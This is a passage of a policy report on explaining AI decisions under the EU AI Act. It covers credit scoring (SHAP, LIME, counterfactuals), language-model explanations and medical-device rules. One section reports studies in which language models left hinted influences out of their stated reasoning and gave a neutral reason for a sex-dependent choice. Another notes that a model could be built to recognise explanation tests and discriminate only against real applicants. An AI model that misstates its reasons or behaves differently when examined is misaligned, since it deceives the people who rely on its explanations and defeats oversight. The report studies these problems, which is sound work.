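SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, applies an idea from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players, and each player's share is now called a Shapley value. SHAP treats the model's inputs, or features, as the players and assigns each one a share of the difference between one applicant's score and the average score.

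Suppose a lender's system scores applicants using only income and debt, and higher scores are better. SHAP handles an unknown feature by filling it in from other applicants and averaging the resulting scores. This example uses just one typical applicant to keep the arithmetic simple.

| What the system knows about the applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither income nor debt | 600 |
| Income only | 570 |
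| Debt only | 560 |
| Both | 500 |

The effect of income depends on when it enters the calculation. Income lowers the score by 30 points if it comes first (from 600 to 570) and by 60 if it comes after debt (from 560 to 500). Its Shapley value is the average of these two effects, −45. Debt lowers the score by 40 points if it comes first and by 70 if it comes after income, so its Shapley value is −55. The two values add up to −100, the change from 600 to 500.

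Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the general formula for feature j among d features:

φ(j) = Σ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! × (v(J ∪ j) − v(J))

The sum covers every set J of other features, and v(J) is the average score when only the features in J are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in J come before j. With two features, both fractions are one half. With 20 features, the sum for each feature covers more than half a million sets, so programs often estimate the values from a sample.

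### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the application that would have produced a different result. Suppose the pass mark is 565. Resetting only the applicant's debt to its reference value would give a score of 570, which passes, while resetting only income would give 560, which does not. A counterfactual explanation that changes a single feature would therefore include only debt.

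Both explanations are correct, but they lead to different advice. The Shapley values attribute the lost points almost evenly to income and debt, so the applicant might look for a better-paid job and then fail again. Reading the values as forecasts is also a mistake. Adding the 55 points attributed to debt back to the score of 500 gives 555, which suggests that clearing the debt would not be enough, but the real score would be 570. The estimate is too low because low income and high debt together lower the score by 100 points, while alone they lower it by 30 and 40. The Shapley calculation splits the extra 30 points equally between them.

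The counterfactual is also incomplete, because an applicant whose income the bank recorded wrongly would not learn from it that income had lowered the score. The bank can avoid this by giving both kinds of explanation, as it did for Ms Peeters.

One refusal may also have several counterfactuals, and the programs that search for them do not always find the smallest change. Their results depend on how the developer measures the size of a change and which features the program is allowed to alter. A lender could therefore present the change it finds most convenient.

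### Different methods, different reasons

LIME, another common method, creates slightly altered copies of an application, scores them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The alterations are random, so a second run can produce different reasons for the same decision.

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a credit model built from a public dataset of 32,581 loans. Eight features appeared in both methods' top ten, but in a different order. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A bank that had to name the main factor could therefore name a different one depending on which method it used.

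Even the direction of an effect can vary between applicants. SHAP gave income the same direction in only 53 of 100 applications. Some of this variation is legitimate, since an income that is enough for a small loan may be too low for a large one. But a bank therefore cannot use a standard sentence about income in every letter.

An explanation can also be true of the model and still leave out what the applicant needs to know. In this dataset, the lender's loan grade already reflected an applicant's credit history, so a past default on file ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs. Pratama and Tseng point out that an explanation based on these rankings would omit the default, even though it had influenced the decision through the grade. An applicant whose file wrongly showed a default would learn only that the grade was poor.

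SHAP and LIME both test the model on artificial applicants, some with combinations of income and debt that no real person has. A dishonest provider could build a model that recognises these artificial cases and treats them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. Research cited by Günther and colleagues shows that people can manipulate many explanation methods, including counterfactuals, and that the manipulation is hard to detect afterwards.

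### When features overlap

Many features carry almost the same information, as salary and bonus often do. If a bank trains its model twice with different random settings, one version may rely more on salary and the other more on bonus, even though the two are equally accurate.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that under such conditions no ranking of features can have all three of these properties:

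- faithful: it follows the order of importance in the model
- stable: it stays the same for every retrained version
- complete: it puts one feature of every pair first, with no ties

A complete ranking has to put either salary or bonus first. If it puts salary first, a stable ranking must do so for every version, which is unfaithful to the version that relies more on bonus.

The theorem assumes that retraining produces models that rank features in opposite orders. This is likely when two features are strongly correlated and about equally useful. In a simulated lending test, 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants got a different top reason depending on which of 25 models produced it. But on real loans from Lending Club, a US lending platform, the order was stable for all three correlated pairs. In their opening example, Caraker and colleagues suggest that the order of income and debt-to-income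 ratio can flip about half the time, but in their synthetic credit data it flipped 8% of the time.

The Lending Club data appear to be the dataset Pratama and Tseng used, since the number of loans and many column names match. On these data, SHAP's order for the correlated pairs remained stable through retraining, but SHAP and LIME disagreed about the overall order. A bank therefore cannot assume that an order that is stable through retraining will also be stable across explanation methods, or the reverse.

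The theorem is also about average importance across all applicants. Caraker and colleagues argue that reasons for single decisions are, on average, at least as unstable, but their argument requires the randomness of training to be roughly independent of the differences between cases.

The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models, average their SHAP values and report ties where the order of the features is unclear. This could improve the general description of a system in its technical documentation. It suits a refusal letter less well, because 24 of the 25 models had no part in the decision, and the CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied. If a bank explains only the fixed model that scored the applicant, the explanation can be faithful to that model even if retraining would change it.

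### What an explanation reveals about a complex model

Applicants usually want to know what to do next. In an example from Günther and colleagues' paper on explanation cards, a bank refuses a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her that $14,000 would have been enough. She plans to save for two years, assuming that $15,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. Neither assumption follows from the explanation, since a complex model could approve her at $14,000 and refuse her at $15,000.

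Günther and colleagues formalised this problem in the 2025 paper. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might treat other cases, beyond those the result itself already rules out. They proved that SHAP values are uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions of any length. Counterfactuals are uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model's output changes smoothly, with no limit on how fast. Giving a finite number of such explanations instead of one does not solve the problem.

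The same methods are informative for simpler models, such as decision trees with a limited number of steps or functions whose output cannot change too quickly, so the theorem does not rule out useful explanations of a bank's model. The model may well give sensible results for a particular applicant and others like her, but she cannot tell this from the explanation alone, and the bank has to check it for her.

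### Explanation cards

An explanation card gives the result of that check in plain language. The loan example from Günther and colleagues uses a decision tree trained on old German credit data. The card advises a refused applicant with no savings to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. It says this will work only if the applicant does not open a checking account. It also says that more savings will do no harm and that housing and other loans make no difference. Changes in other features, such as a new job, could still lead to a refusal.

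An ordinary counterfactual would have left out the warning about the checking account, so the applicant might have opened one along with the savings account. The warning is also useful to the bank, which may want to find out why its model would reject someone for opening a checking account.

The card for doctors deals with the earlier heart-disease example, in which the SHAP values for age could mislead. It plots the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients and adds two lines showing how much the prediction changes when only age changes. The doctor can use the plot to judge the effect of age if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart.

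Cards cannot make an erratic model predictable. If the advice holds only within a tiny range, an accurate card will state that range, and the applicant will see that the advice is of little use. Günther and colleagues suggest that cards could help providers meet Article 13 and give deployers material for an Article 86 explanation. Producing a card requires running the model on many nearby cases, so a lender that buys only finished scores would need its supplier's help.

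### Scoring the methods against the Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to measure how well ten explanation methods fit the Act. They rated each from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity, and weighted the ratings by what they thought each article requires. For Article 86, SHAP came first with 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, scored 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build a set of rules, scored 0.67. SHAP also came first for Articles 13 and 14 and for the technical documentation.

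The ranking is a reasonable starting point for choosing software, but its scores are given to more decimal places than the method supports. ChatGPT drafted the initial ratings, and the researchers then revised all of them using the literature. They found that moderate changes to the legal weights did not change the rankings, but they did not test changes to the ratings. SHAP received 5 out of 5 for including the features that matter and leaving out those that do not, which is little evidence that an applicant can draw correct conclusions from the numbers. The researchers warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

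They also left out models that people can interpret directly, which may be the better choice for many lenders.

### Models that people can read directly

The case for interpretable models is that their explanation is the calculation itself. An additive model, for example, adds up a separate contribution from each feature. If the lender in the first example used one, low income would lower the score by 30 points and high debt by 40, whatever the other value was. The score would be 530, and the explanation would correctly predict that clearing the debt would raise it by exactly 40.

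Such models are already common in lending. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), logistic regression became the industry default by the 1990s and remains so in regulated retail lending. Newer methods combine many decision trees. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) explains that because each tree may use several features, it is hard to tell how much each feature contributed.

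The argument against interpretable models is that they make more mistakes. Researchers often measure the accuracy of credit scoring models by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Pratama and Tseng tested their models on 6,517 loans, of which 1,422 defaulted.

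| Model | AUC | Good borrowers wrongly flagged | Defaults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.866 | 570 | 473 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.940 | 44 | 370 |
| Combination of five models | 0.954 | 40 | 364 |

A lender using logistic regression would have wrongly refused 11% of the good borrowers, compared with less than 1% for a lender using the random forest. The most complex model caught only six more defaults than the random forest. A 2015 comparison of 41 methods on several credit datasets found a smaller advantage for combined models, of 3 to 5 percentage points of AUC.

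These comparisons show how much performance a lender loses by using the simplest interpretable model, but there are other interpretable models. An explainable boosting machine learns a curve for each feature and adds up the results. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), which proposes improvements to these machines, describes their accuracy as comparable to that of random forests. Another approach adds a few rules from decision trees to a logistic regression. Pratama and Tseng tested neither, so their results do not show how much of the gap a lender could close without an opaque model. A lender that wants to defend an opaque model should compare it with these alternatives on its own data.

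The results do not carry over to hospitals, where the data and the consequences of a mistake differ. The strongest objection to interpretable models also comes from medicine. On an X-ray, a single pixel means nothing by itself, because the same position may show lung in one patient and rib in another. A model that adds up a fixed contribution from each pixel therefore has little chance of recognising pneumonia. Free text has the same problem, because the meaning of a word in a doctor's note depends on the words around it.

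Providers can sometimes limit the opaque part of a system. For example, an image model could measure a shadow on the lung, and a short published rule could set the size that needs attention. Nobody could fully explain how the model arrived at the measurement, but a radiologist could check it against the X-ray.

### Reasons written by language models

A language model can produce a fluent explanation for any decision. But it generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, which does not guarantee that the stated reasons are the ones that determined the decision. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it is consistent with the model's actual decision process.

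Some lenders might leave the scoring to a conventional model and use a language model only to turn SHAP values into sentences, but those sentences can still be wrong. Pratama and Tseng used Phi-2, a small language model, to explain why an applicant who wanted to borrow a full year's income had a 94% estimated risk of default. The generated text listed the applicant's age, income and plan to start a business as factors that had increased the risk, but all three had reduced it, according to the figures behind the explanation. The text also left out the size of the loan, which was by far the most important factor.

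This was one case with a weak model, so it gives no error rate. But it shows that careful instructions are not enough, because the prompt had told the model to use only the supplied factors. Pratama and Tseng recommend automatically checking each generated sentence against the numbers and falling back on a fixed template if the check fails.

The problem is harder when the language model makes the decision itself, because there may be no separate calculation to check its reasons against. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats such reasons as unverified claims and compares them with SHAP values, which have the weaknesses described above. Using a small language model as a scorer may also bring little benefit. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), three models with three to nine billion parameters reached an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.67 on loan repayment.

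### Testing whether the stated reasons are true

In one common experiment, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably influenced it, and an accurate account of its reasoning should mention the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

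In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Depending on the model, they acknowledged 39.7% to 89.9% of the hints that had changed their answers. For hints about what the user believed, the overall rate was 53.9%. This result matters to banks because a loan file may contain a remark from a manager who expects a refusal.

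Which text the bank keeps also matters. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a log of only the final answers would omit most of them. The exact rates are uncertain. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result, that a model's explanation of one case helps to predict what it will do in a similar one. The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, including patients with possible heart disease. Five other language models predicted each model's answer to the second case in a pair, with and without its explanation of the first. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. For example, if the predictions were right 80% of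 the time without an explanation, a 30% reduction in errors would raise this to 86%.

The models' own explanations also worked better than other models' explanations of the same answers, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about how it decides. But 5% to 15% of them were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

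An explanation like that would be alarming in a discrimination case, because it gave a neutral principle for a decision that depended on sex. But it does not seem typical. When the models predicted people's incomes, changes in sex or race were no more likely than other changes to make an explanation misleading. Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations helped language models make predictions, so patients or loan officers might benefit more or less than the models did.

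### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also study the numbers it computes while producing an answer. In probing, they train a small classifier to detect a particular piece of information in those numbers. Young cites work on whether the numbers contain information about an answer's correctness that the model's written reasoning leaves out.

A probe might show, for instance, that a lending model had computed an applicant's probable ethnicity from a name and address. It would not show that this affected the decision, because a model can compute something without using it. To test that, researchers would have to change the relevant numbers inside the model and see whether the refusal became an approval. This would test only one suspected factor, while a refusal letter has to give the main reasons. For now, probing is better suited to investigating a suspicion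 than to explaining a routine decision, and a company that uses a closed model cannot do it at all.

Most deployers will learn more from changing the input. Suppose a language model refuses an applicant and cites her short time in her job. The bank can run her file 100 times unchanged and 100 times with her time in the job changed to ten years. If approvals rise only from 8 to 11, the stated reason explains very little. If removing a manager's sceptical note instead raises approvals to 90, the note explains the refusal much better than the reason the model gave.

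## Medical devices and other health systems

Hospitals use many of the same kinds of models as banks, but most of their diagnostic software falls under the Act by a different route. Software used to detect tumours in X-rays is usually a medical device, and it is high-risk if a notified body has to check it. Software used to decide who may receive care, or who receives it first, can be high-risk without being a device. Appointment-booking software and many other hospital systems are not high-risk.

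### Which medical devices are high-risk

EU device law covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) sorts devices into classes from I (lowest risk) to III (highest). A parallel regulation, the IVDR, sorts tests on samples such as blood into classes A to D. The class largely determines whether a notified body has to assess the device, and therefore whether its AI is high-risk.

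The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which consists of member states' representatives, sets out the results in the guidance document MDCG 2025-6 (MDCG, 2025). The AI Board, the corresponding group for the AI Act, has endorsed the document.

| Device | Notified body needed? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I, ordinary | No | No |
| MDR class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
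| MDR classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| Products without a medical purpose listed in MDR Annex XVI, such as cosmetic lasers | Yes, except some non-invasive class I products | Yes, with the same exception |
| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR classes B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| Devices that a hospital makes and uses in-house under Article 5(5) | No | No |

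According to MDCG, most medical AI is in at least class IIa or class B, so most of it is high-risk. High-risk status under the Act does not raise a device's class, but a change in device law can remove that status. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) describes a Commission proposal to revise device law so that the involvement of notified bodies is more proportionate to risk. Any device that no longer needed a notified body would also stop being high-risk through the device route.

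A hospital that develops a tumour detector for its own patients does not need a notified body if it meets the conditions of Article 5(5), so its detector is not high-risk. A company that sold the same software to the hospital would have to meet all the high-risk requirements. A missed tumour harms a patient just as much in either case, but no outside body has checked the hospital's version. The MDCG acknowledges the risk and promises further guidance on in-house devices.

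The narrower definition of "safety component" in the Omnibus matters for AI inside a larger device, such as a feature that shortens an X-ray machine's scanning time, but does not help companies that sell diagnostic software as a device in its own right. The X-ray feature still counts as a safety component if a fault in it could expose patients to too much radiation. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission applies similar reasoning to AI that makes a gas boiler more efficient but could cause a carbon monoxide leak if it failed.

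MDCG 2025-6 is not binding and is partly out of date. It gives the old start date of August 2027. It also assesses each unit of an older device separately when deciding whether the Act applies, whereas the Omnibus recital bases this on the first unit of the same type.

### Access to care and emergency triage

Annex III lists two health uses. Point 5(a), on eligibility for care, covers only systems used by public authorities or organisations acting for them. Point 5(d) covers emergency calls, dispatch and triage. The European Commission's draft guidelines give examples of systems that these points cover and systems that they do not.

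| System | Status in the draft | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Invites people to screening after checking whether they qualify | High-risk, 5(a) | It evaluates eligibility |
| Identifies people who may need preventive care | Not high-risk | Its output does not affect who gets the care |
| Divides limited home-care hours among eligible people | High-risk, 5(a) | It affects access to care |
| Summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits | Exempt under Article 6(3) | The official must still review the reports |
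| Ranks emergency patients without assessing them clinically | High-risk, 5(d) | It sets priorities |
| Listens to emergency calls for signs of danger to life | High-risk, 5(d) | It helps to classify the call |
| Transcribes unclear emergency calls and picks out keywords | Not high-risk | It does not judge urgency |
| Schedules appointments, or estimates healing times to plan beds | Not high-risk | Point 5(d) does not list these uses |

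Some of these distinctions will be hard to maintain in practice. Suppose a public clinic uses software to find 2,000 people who might benefit from a heart check, but has only 500 appointments. If the clinic invites everyone and books them in the order they reply, the software has only identified people. If the clinic starts with the 500 people the software ranks highest, the software influences access to care, and the Commission's reason for leaving the software outside point 5(a) no longer applies.

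The exemption for summaries also depends on whether officials read the reports as well as the summary. Reading both saves little time, but officials can then notice omissions. If they save time by reading only the summary, they no longer meet the condition for the exemption. The provider could at least link each sentence of the summary to the page it came from.

A triage system that assesses symptoms will often be both a medical device and an Annex III system. The European Parliament and Council made clear in the Omnibus that the provider of such a system follows the assessment procedure in device law. They did not say whether the Annex III start date of December 2027 or the device date of August 2028 applies. MDCG states that Annex I "alone should prevail", which favours the later date, but it was answering a question about conformity assessment. In the Commission's draft, a triage device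 falls under point 5(d) and is "also" high-risk as a device. This reading favours the earlier date and would preserve the patient's right to an explanation under Article 86, which does not cover systems that are high-risk only as devices.

The Commission's reading also limits the exception for hospitals that develop their own software. A triage system is high-risk under Annex III even if the device route does not apply to it. A hospital could therefore build its own tumour detector without meeting the high-risk requirements, but would have to meet them for its own emergency triage system.

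### Transcription tools and clinical chatbots

Some doctors use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. If it only writes down what the doctor and patient said, it probably has no medical purpose and is not a medical device. The doctor is not deciding whether the patient is eligible for care either, so Annex III does not apply. The software can still do harm, for example by dropping the "not" from "not allergic to penicillin" or from a warning not to take a drug. The doctor has to catch such mistakes when reading the draft.

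If the same software suggests a diagnosis or a dose, it is likely to be a medical device, probably in class IIa or above. This depends on the provider's intended purpose, which the Commission looks for in sales material as well as in the instructions. A vendor that advertises its software as catching missed diagnoses will find it hard to argue that it is only a transcription tool.

A transcription tool falls under point 5(a) when an official uses it to interview an applicant for care. The Commission would exempt the tool if the official is present at the interview and can check the summary.

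The rules for a health chatbot depend on what it does. One that tells patients when a clinic is open only has to disclose that it is a machine, while one that recommends treatment for a patient's symptoms is likely to be a medical device. A maker that builds such a device on a closed language model has to meet the same requirements, even though it cannot inspect the model. The Commission's draft also treats a mental-health chatbot as high-risk under point 5(d) if it assesses how urgently people in crisis need help, even without making a diagnosis.

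A doctor may also put a patient's symptoms into a general-purpose chatbot. This does not by itself make the chatbot high-risk if its provider does not intend it for diagnosis. That could change if a hospital officially adopted the chatbot as a diagnostic tool. Under Article 25, an organisation becomes the provider of a system when it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

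### A mammography reader from file to hospital

Suppose a company sells software that reads screening mammograms, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious areas. A radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The software is a medical device in class IIa or above.

The company keeps a single technical file for both device law and the Act. Device law already requires the file to describe the software's architecture, how it turns inputs into outputs, how the company controls risks and what clinical evidence supports its use. The Act adds details of the training, validation and testing data, and of how the company looked for bias. For breast-screening software, the company might have to record how many training images came from women with dense breasts, in whom tumours are harder to see. It must also consider risks to fundamental rights, so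 a lower detection rate in one ethnic group is a possible discrimination problem as well as a safety problem.

The notified body already audits the company's quality management and reviews technical documentation. Under the Act, it must also assess the AI requirements as part of the same procedure. If the company sells several similar products, however, the notified body may not have read the file on this reader. Before issuing a certificate, it needs to examine only one representative device from each category in class IIa, and one from each generic group in class IIb. MDCG confirms that these sampling rules also apply to AI.

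Notified bodies also need to be designated under the Act to assess AI, and those already approved under device law must apply by 28 January 2028. For now, the Omnibus lets them assess AI without this designation, provided authorities have checked their independence and expertise against certain requirements of the Act. Recital 18 describes this interim power as lasting 18 months from July 2026, so it might end six months before the device rules start. The company should therefore ask early whether its notified body has applied. It should also ask which types of AI the application covers, because the Omnibus has separate codes for systems that process images and for generative AI.

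The Act's instructions for use also build on device law, which already requires the company to describe the AI reader's purpose, operation, limits and risks, and any special training users need. The Act's instructions are for the "deployer", normally the hospital, which MDCG warns is not the same as the "user" in device law, here the radiologist. The Act adds information that helps the hospital organise oversight, such as what a score of 7 means, how often the AI reader misses cancers in different groups of women, and how to overrule it.

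A radiologist can easily overrule an AI mammography reader by ignoring its mark. MDCG gives the harder example of a highly autonomous surgical robot, where human intervention at a critical moment could put the patient at risk. The manufacturer then has to decide when staff can safely intervene, and a stop button that always works could be the wrong design.

The Act adds much more on logging. Device law gives each device an identifier that follows it through the supply chain. This helps authorities find the hospitals that received a faulty device, but it does not show what the AI reader did with a particular mammogram. Article 12 of the Act requires the reader to record events while it operates.

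Suppose the software gives a woman a score of 2 in March 2029, the radiologist sees nothing suspicious, and she finds a lump in September 2030. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs ended about a year earlier. Without the log, the hospital may be unable to tell which version of the software scored her mammogram or what the score was. The company also needs such cases to calculate how many cancers its software misses. A programme that screens women every two years should therefore keep its logs at least until the next round.

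### Updates planned in advance

The company will probably want to retrain its reader as hospitals buy new scanners. Device law requires procedures for managing changes, and the notified body may have to approve changes to a certified device. The Act separately requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the company supplies the new version only to hospitals that already use the old one.

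The company can avoid repeated assessments by describing planned changes in the technical documentation, so that the notified body can check them during the first assessment. Later updates that follow the plan are not substantial modifications. MDCG adds that they should not count as changes to the certified device under device law either, so a single check could cover several years of updates.

According to MDCG, the plan must clearly specify the changes, the performance expected at the start and how the company will validate and manage later versions. A plan for the mammography reader might allow yearly retraining on images from new scanners. Before each release, the company would test the new version on 20,000 mammograms kept out of training. It would release the new version only if that version found at least as many cancers as the certified one, with no more false alarms, overall and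 among women with dense breasts. A version that decided whom to call back without a radiologist would fall outside the plan and need a new assessment.

Performance can decline unnoticed even under a good plan. If the company uses the same test images every year, it may gradually favour versions that happen to do well on those images. It should keep adding new images and check the results against the cancers that hospitals later report.

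It is less clear whether the rule covers software that stays fixed between updates. Article 43(4) and MDCG refer to systems that "continue to learn" after they reach the market. Many medical products do not learn in use and change only when the company releases a new version. The exemption in Article 3 is broader, because its definition of substantial modification excludes any change the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment. Under that definition, a plan can also cover yearly retraining of a fixed model, which makes sense because a fixed model is easier to test before release.

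The Commission still has to issue guidelines on substantial modification. In 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum was working on guidance about planned changes, and MDCG expected it to serve as a basis for EU guidance.

### When the reader misses a cancer

Under device law, manufacturers report serious incidents to the authorities and correct the cause, a system called vigilance. The Act leaves most of this in place. For medical devices, Article 73(10) limits the Act's own incident reports to breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If a software fault made an AI system that reads scans miss tumours, the manufacturer would report it under device law. The manufacturer might also have to report under the Act if the system discriminated against women from an ethnic minority.

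The Act adds more to the monitoring that comes before a report. The hospital must itself monitor the reader and inform the company of risks. Where relevant, the company must also examine how its reader interacts with other AI systems, such as one that first enhances the images.

The technical file will show that the software misses some cancers, so one missed cancer does not prove that it is faulty. A rise in missed cancers after an update is more suspicious, but the hospital can link the rise to the update only if it knows which version read each mammogram.

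### Can proof of accuracy replace an explanation?

Mammography is a good test of this question because the evidence is unusually strong. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had also shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by the medical news site ecancer.

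At these rates, screening with AI would find 805 of every 1,000 cancers, compared with 738 without it. Most women would probably value the 67 additional detections more than an explanation of how the software works. Doctors likewise often prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. The evidence that explanations help is weaker. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps did not significantly protect clinicians from a biased model. A strict requirement for explanations could keep accurate software out of hospitals without making anyone safer.

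However, screening with AI would still miss 195 of the 1,000 cancers, and a radiologist cannot tell from an average whether the mammogram on the screen shows one of them. The trial also tested particular software in Swedish screening. Results may differ at a hospital with different scanners or patients, or at a Swedish hospital after a software update. An explanation can sometimes reveal a fault that does not show up in an average, such as the software reacting to a label in the corner of the image instead of the breast tissue.

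Under the AI Act, accuracy cannot fully replace transparency, because Article 13 requires transparency and Article 15 separately requires accuracy. In non-binding guidance, the MDCG calls explainability a binding obligation and says deployers must be able to understand the "logic, limitations, and behaviour" of the AI in a device, which is more than Article 13 expressly requires. Clear documentation might be enough for a radiologist, who can also see the image the AI analysed.

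How much an explanation helps also depends on the result. If the software marks a spot, the radiologist can examine it without knowing how the neural network found it. If the software gives a low score because it missed a tumour, it marks nothing, and a heatmap of the areas that influenced the score is unlikely to draw attention to the tumour either.

Hospitals can save work on mammograms with low scores. In the Swedish trial, the score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. For women with low scores, reliable error rates are therefore more useful than explanations. The hospital could have a second radiologist read a random sample of these mammograms to check whether the published rates hold for its own patients.

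Device law requires clinical evidence but gives manufacturers some choice in how to validate their software. They do not always need a large randomised trial, so many devices will reach hospitals with weaker evidence. A company that has tested its software only on old images has a much weaker case for asking doctors to trust a result they cannot check.

### The dispute over overlapping rules

Manufacturers want device law to be the main or only set of rules for their products. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the industry association MedTech Europe, gives the example of pathology software that helps detect cancer. Its manufacturer already has to show that the software is clinically valid and monitor its safety after sale. The association argues that a separate assessment of the AI would not add "a single meaningful patient safety check".

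However, the Act does not require a separate assessment. The company in the mammography example can use one technical file and one procedure. The extra work comes from the additional requirements and from the notified body's second authorisation. Some requirements, such as those on risk and quality management, overlap heavily with device law. Others have no close equivalent there, including the duty to log what the software does and the hospital's duty to monitor it.

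Manufacturers have a stronger argument about timing. *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026), a position paper by the German manufacturers' association BVMed, points out that authorities, authorised notified bodies and harmonised standards were still missing in March 2026. Companies can hardly benefit from a combined assessment until notified bodies are authorised to carry it out.

The Commission can use its new power under the Omnibus to remove real duplication in the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, as long as overall protection does not fall. Judging by MDCG's comparison, quality management is a good candidate for this and logging is a poor one. Hospitals' duties are in Article 26, so the Commission cannot use this power to limit them.

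The Commission must use this power by 2 August 2027, but Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. If it acts on the last day, manufacturers may not know until February 2028 which duties will apply to them that August.

In December 2025, the Commission had proposed a much larger change as part of its revision of device law. The proposal would move both device regulations from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the Act's high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted further acts to apply them. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, the Commission would have to take those requirements into account when adopting acts under device law. This is weaker than the duty to adopt them by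 a fixed date that the Omnibus imposed when it moved machinery to Section B.

Medical Device Network reports that Parliament backed the same move for devices on 26 March 2026, during the Omnibus negotiations. The Council wanted both sets of rules to apply, and its position prevailed. MedTech Europe now calls the revision of device law the "critical vehicle" for addressing its remaining concerns.

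Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a briefing by a non-profit, objects that the move would leave devices with a high-risk label but no meaningful high-risk duties, and argues that copying the Act's requirements into device law would not close the gap. The machinery rules partly support this concern. For machinery, the Commission must carry over the requirements on logging, transparency and human oversight, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. If it followed the same model for devices, the Act could stop requiring hospitals to monitor the software and to give the staff who oversee it enough training and authority.

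That loss would directly affect doctors. Their European association, CPME, published *Proposed amendments to the Commission’s Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026) in March. In *Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), the consumer group BEUC recalls its earlier demand that simplification must not compromise patient safety.

In June 2026, the Council of the EU reported that several governments supported limiting how far the Act applies to devices, although some wanted to add to the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements under device law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has since approved a version of the revision that largely keeps the Commission's proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that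 Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on a final text.

Gilbert, an expert interviewed by Medical Device Network, welcomes the idea of putting the AI requirements into device law but expects a "disorderly transition". Manufacturers already have to plan without knowing whether the change will happen. If they prepare for August 2028, they may spend money on requirements that no longer apply directly by then. If they wait and the change doesn't happen, they may have too little time to add logging to their software and have a notified body assess it.

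## Lending and insurance

Banks and insurers can plan with more certainty than device makers, because Annex III names their high-risk uses directly and the duties start on 2 December 2027. Point 5(b) covers AI systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. A large bank may run hundreds of models related to credit, and how many of them count as high-risk depends heavily on how authorities interpret point 5(b).

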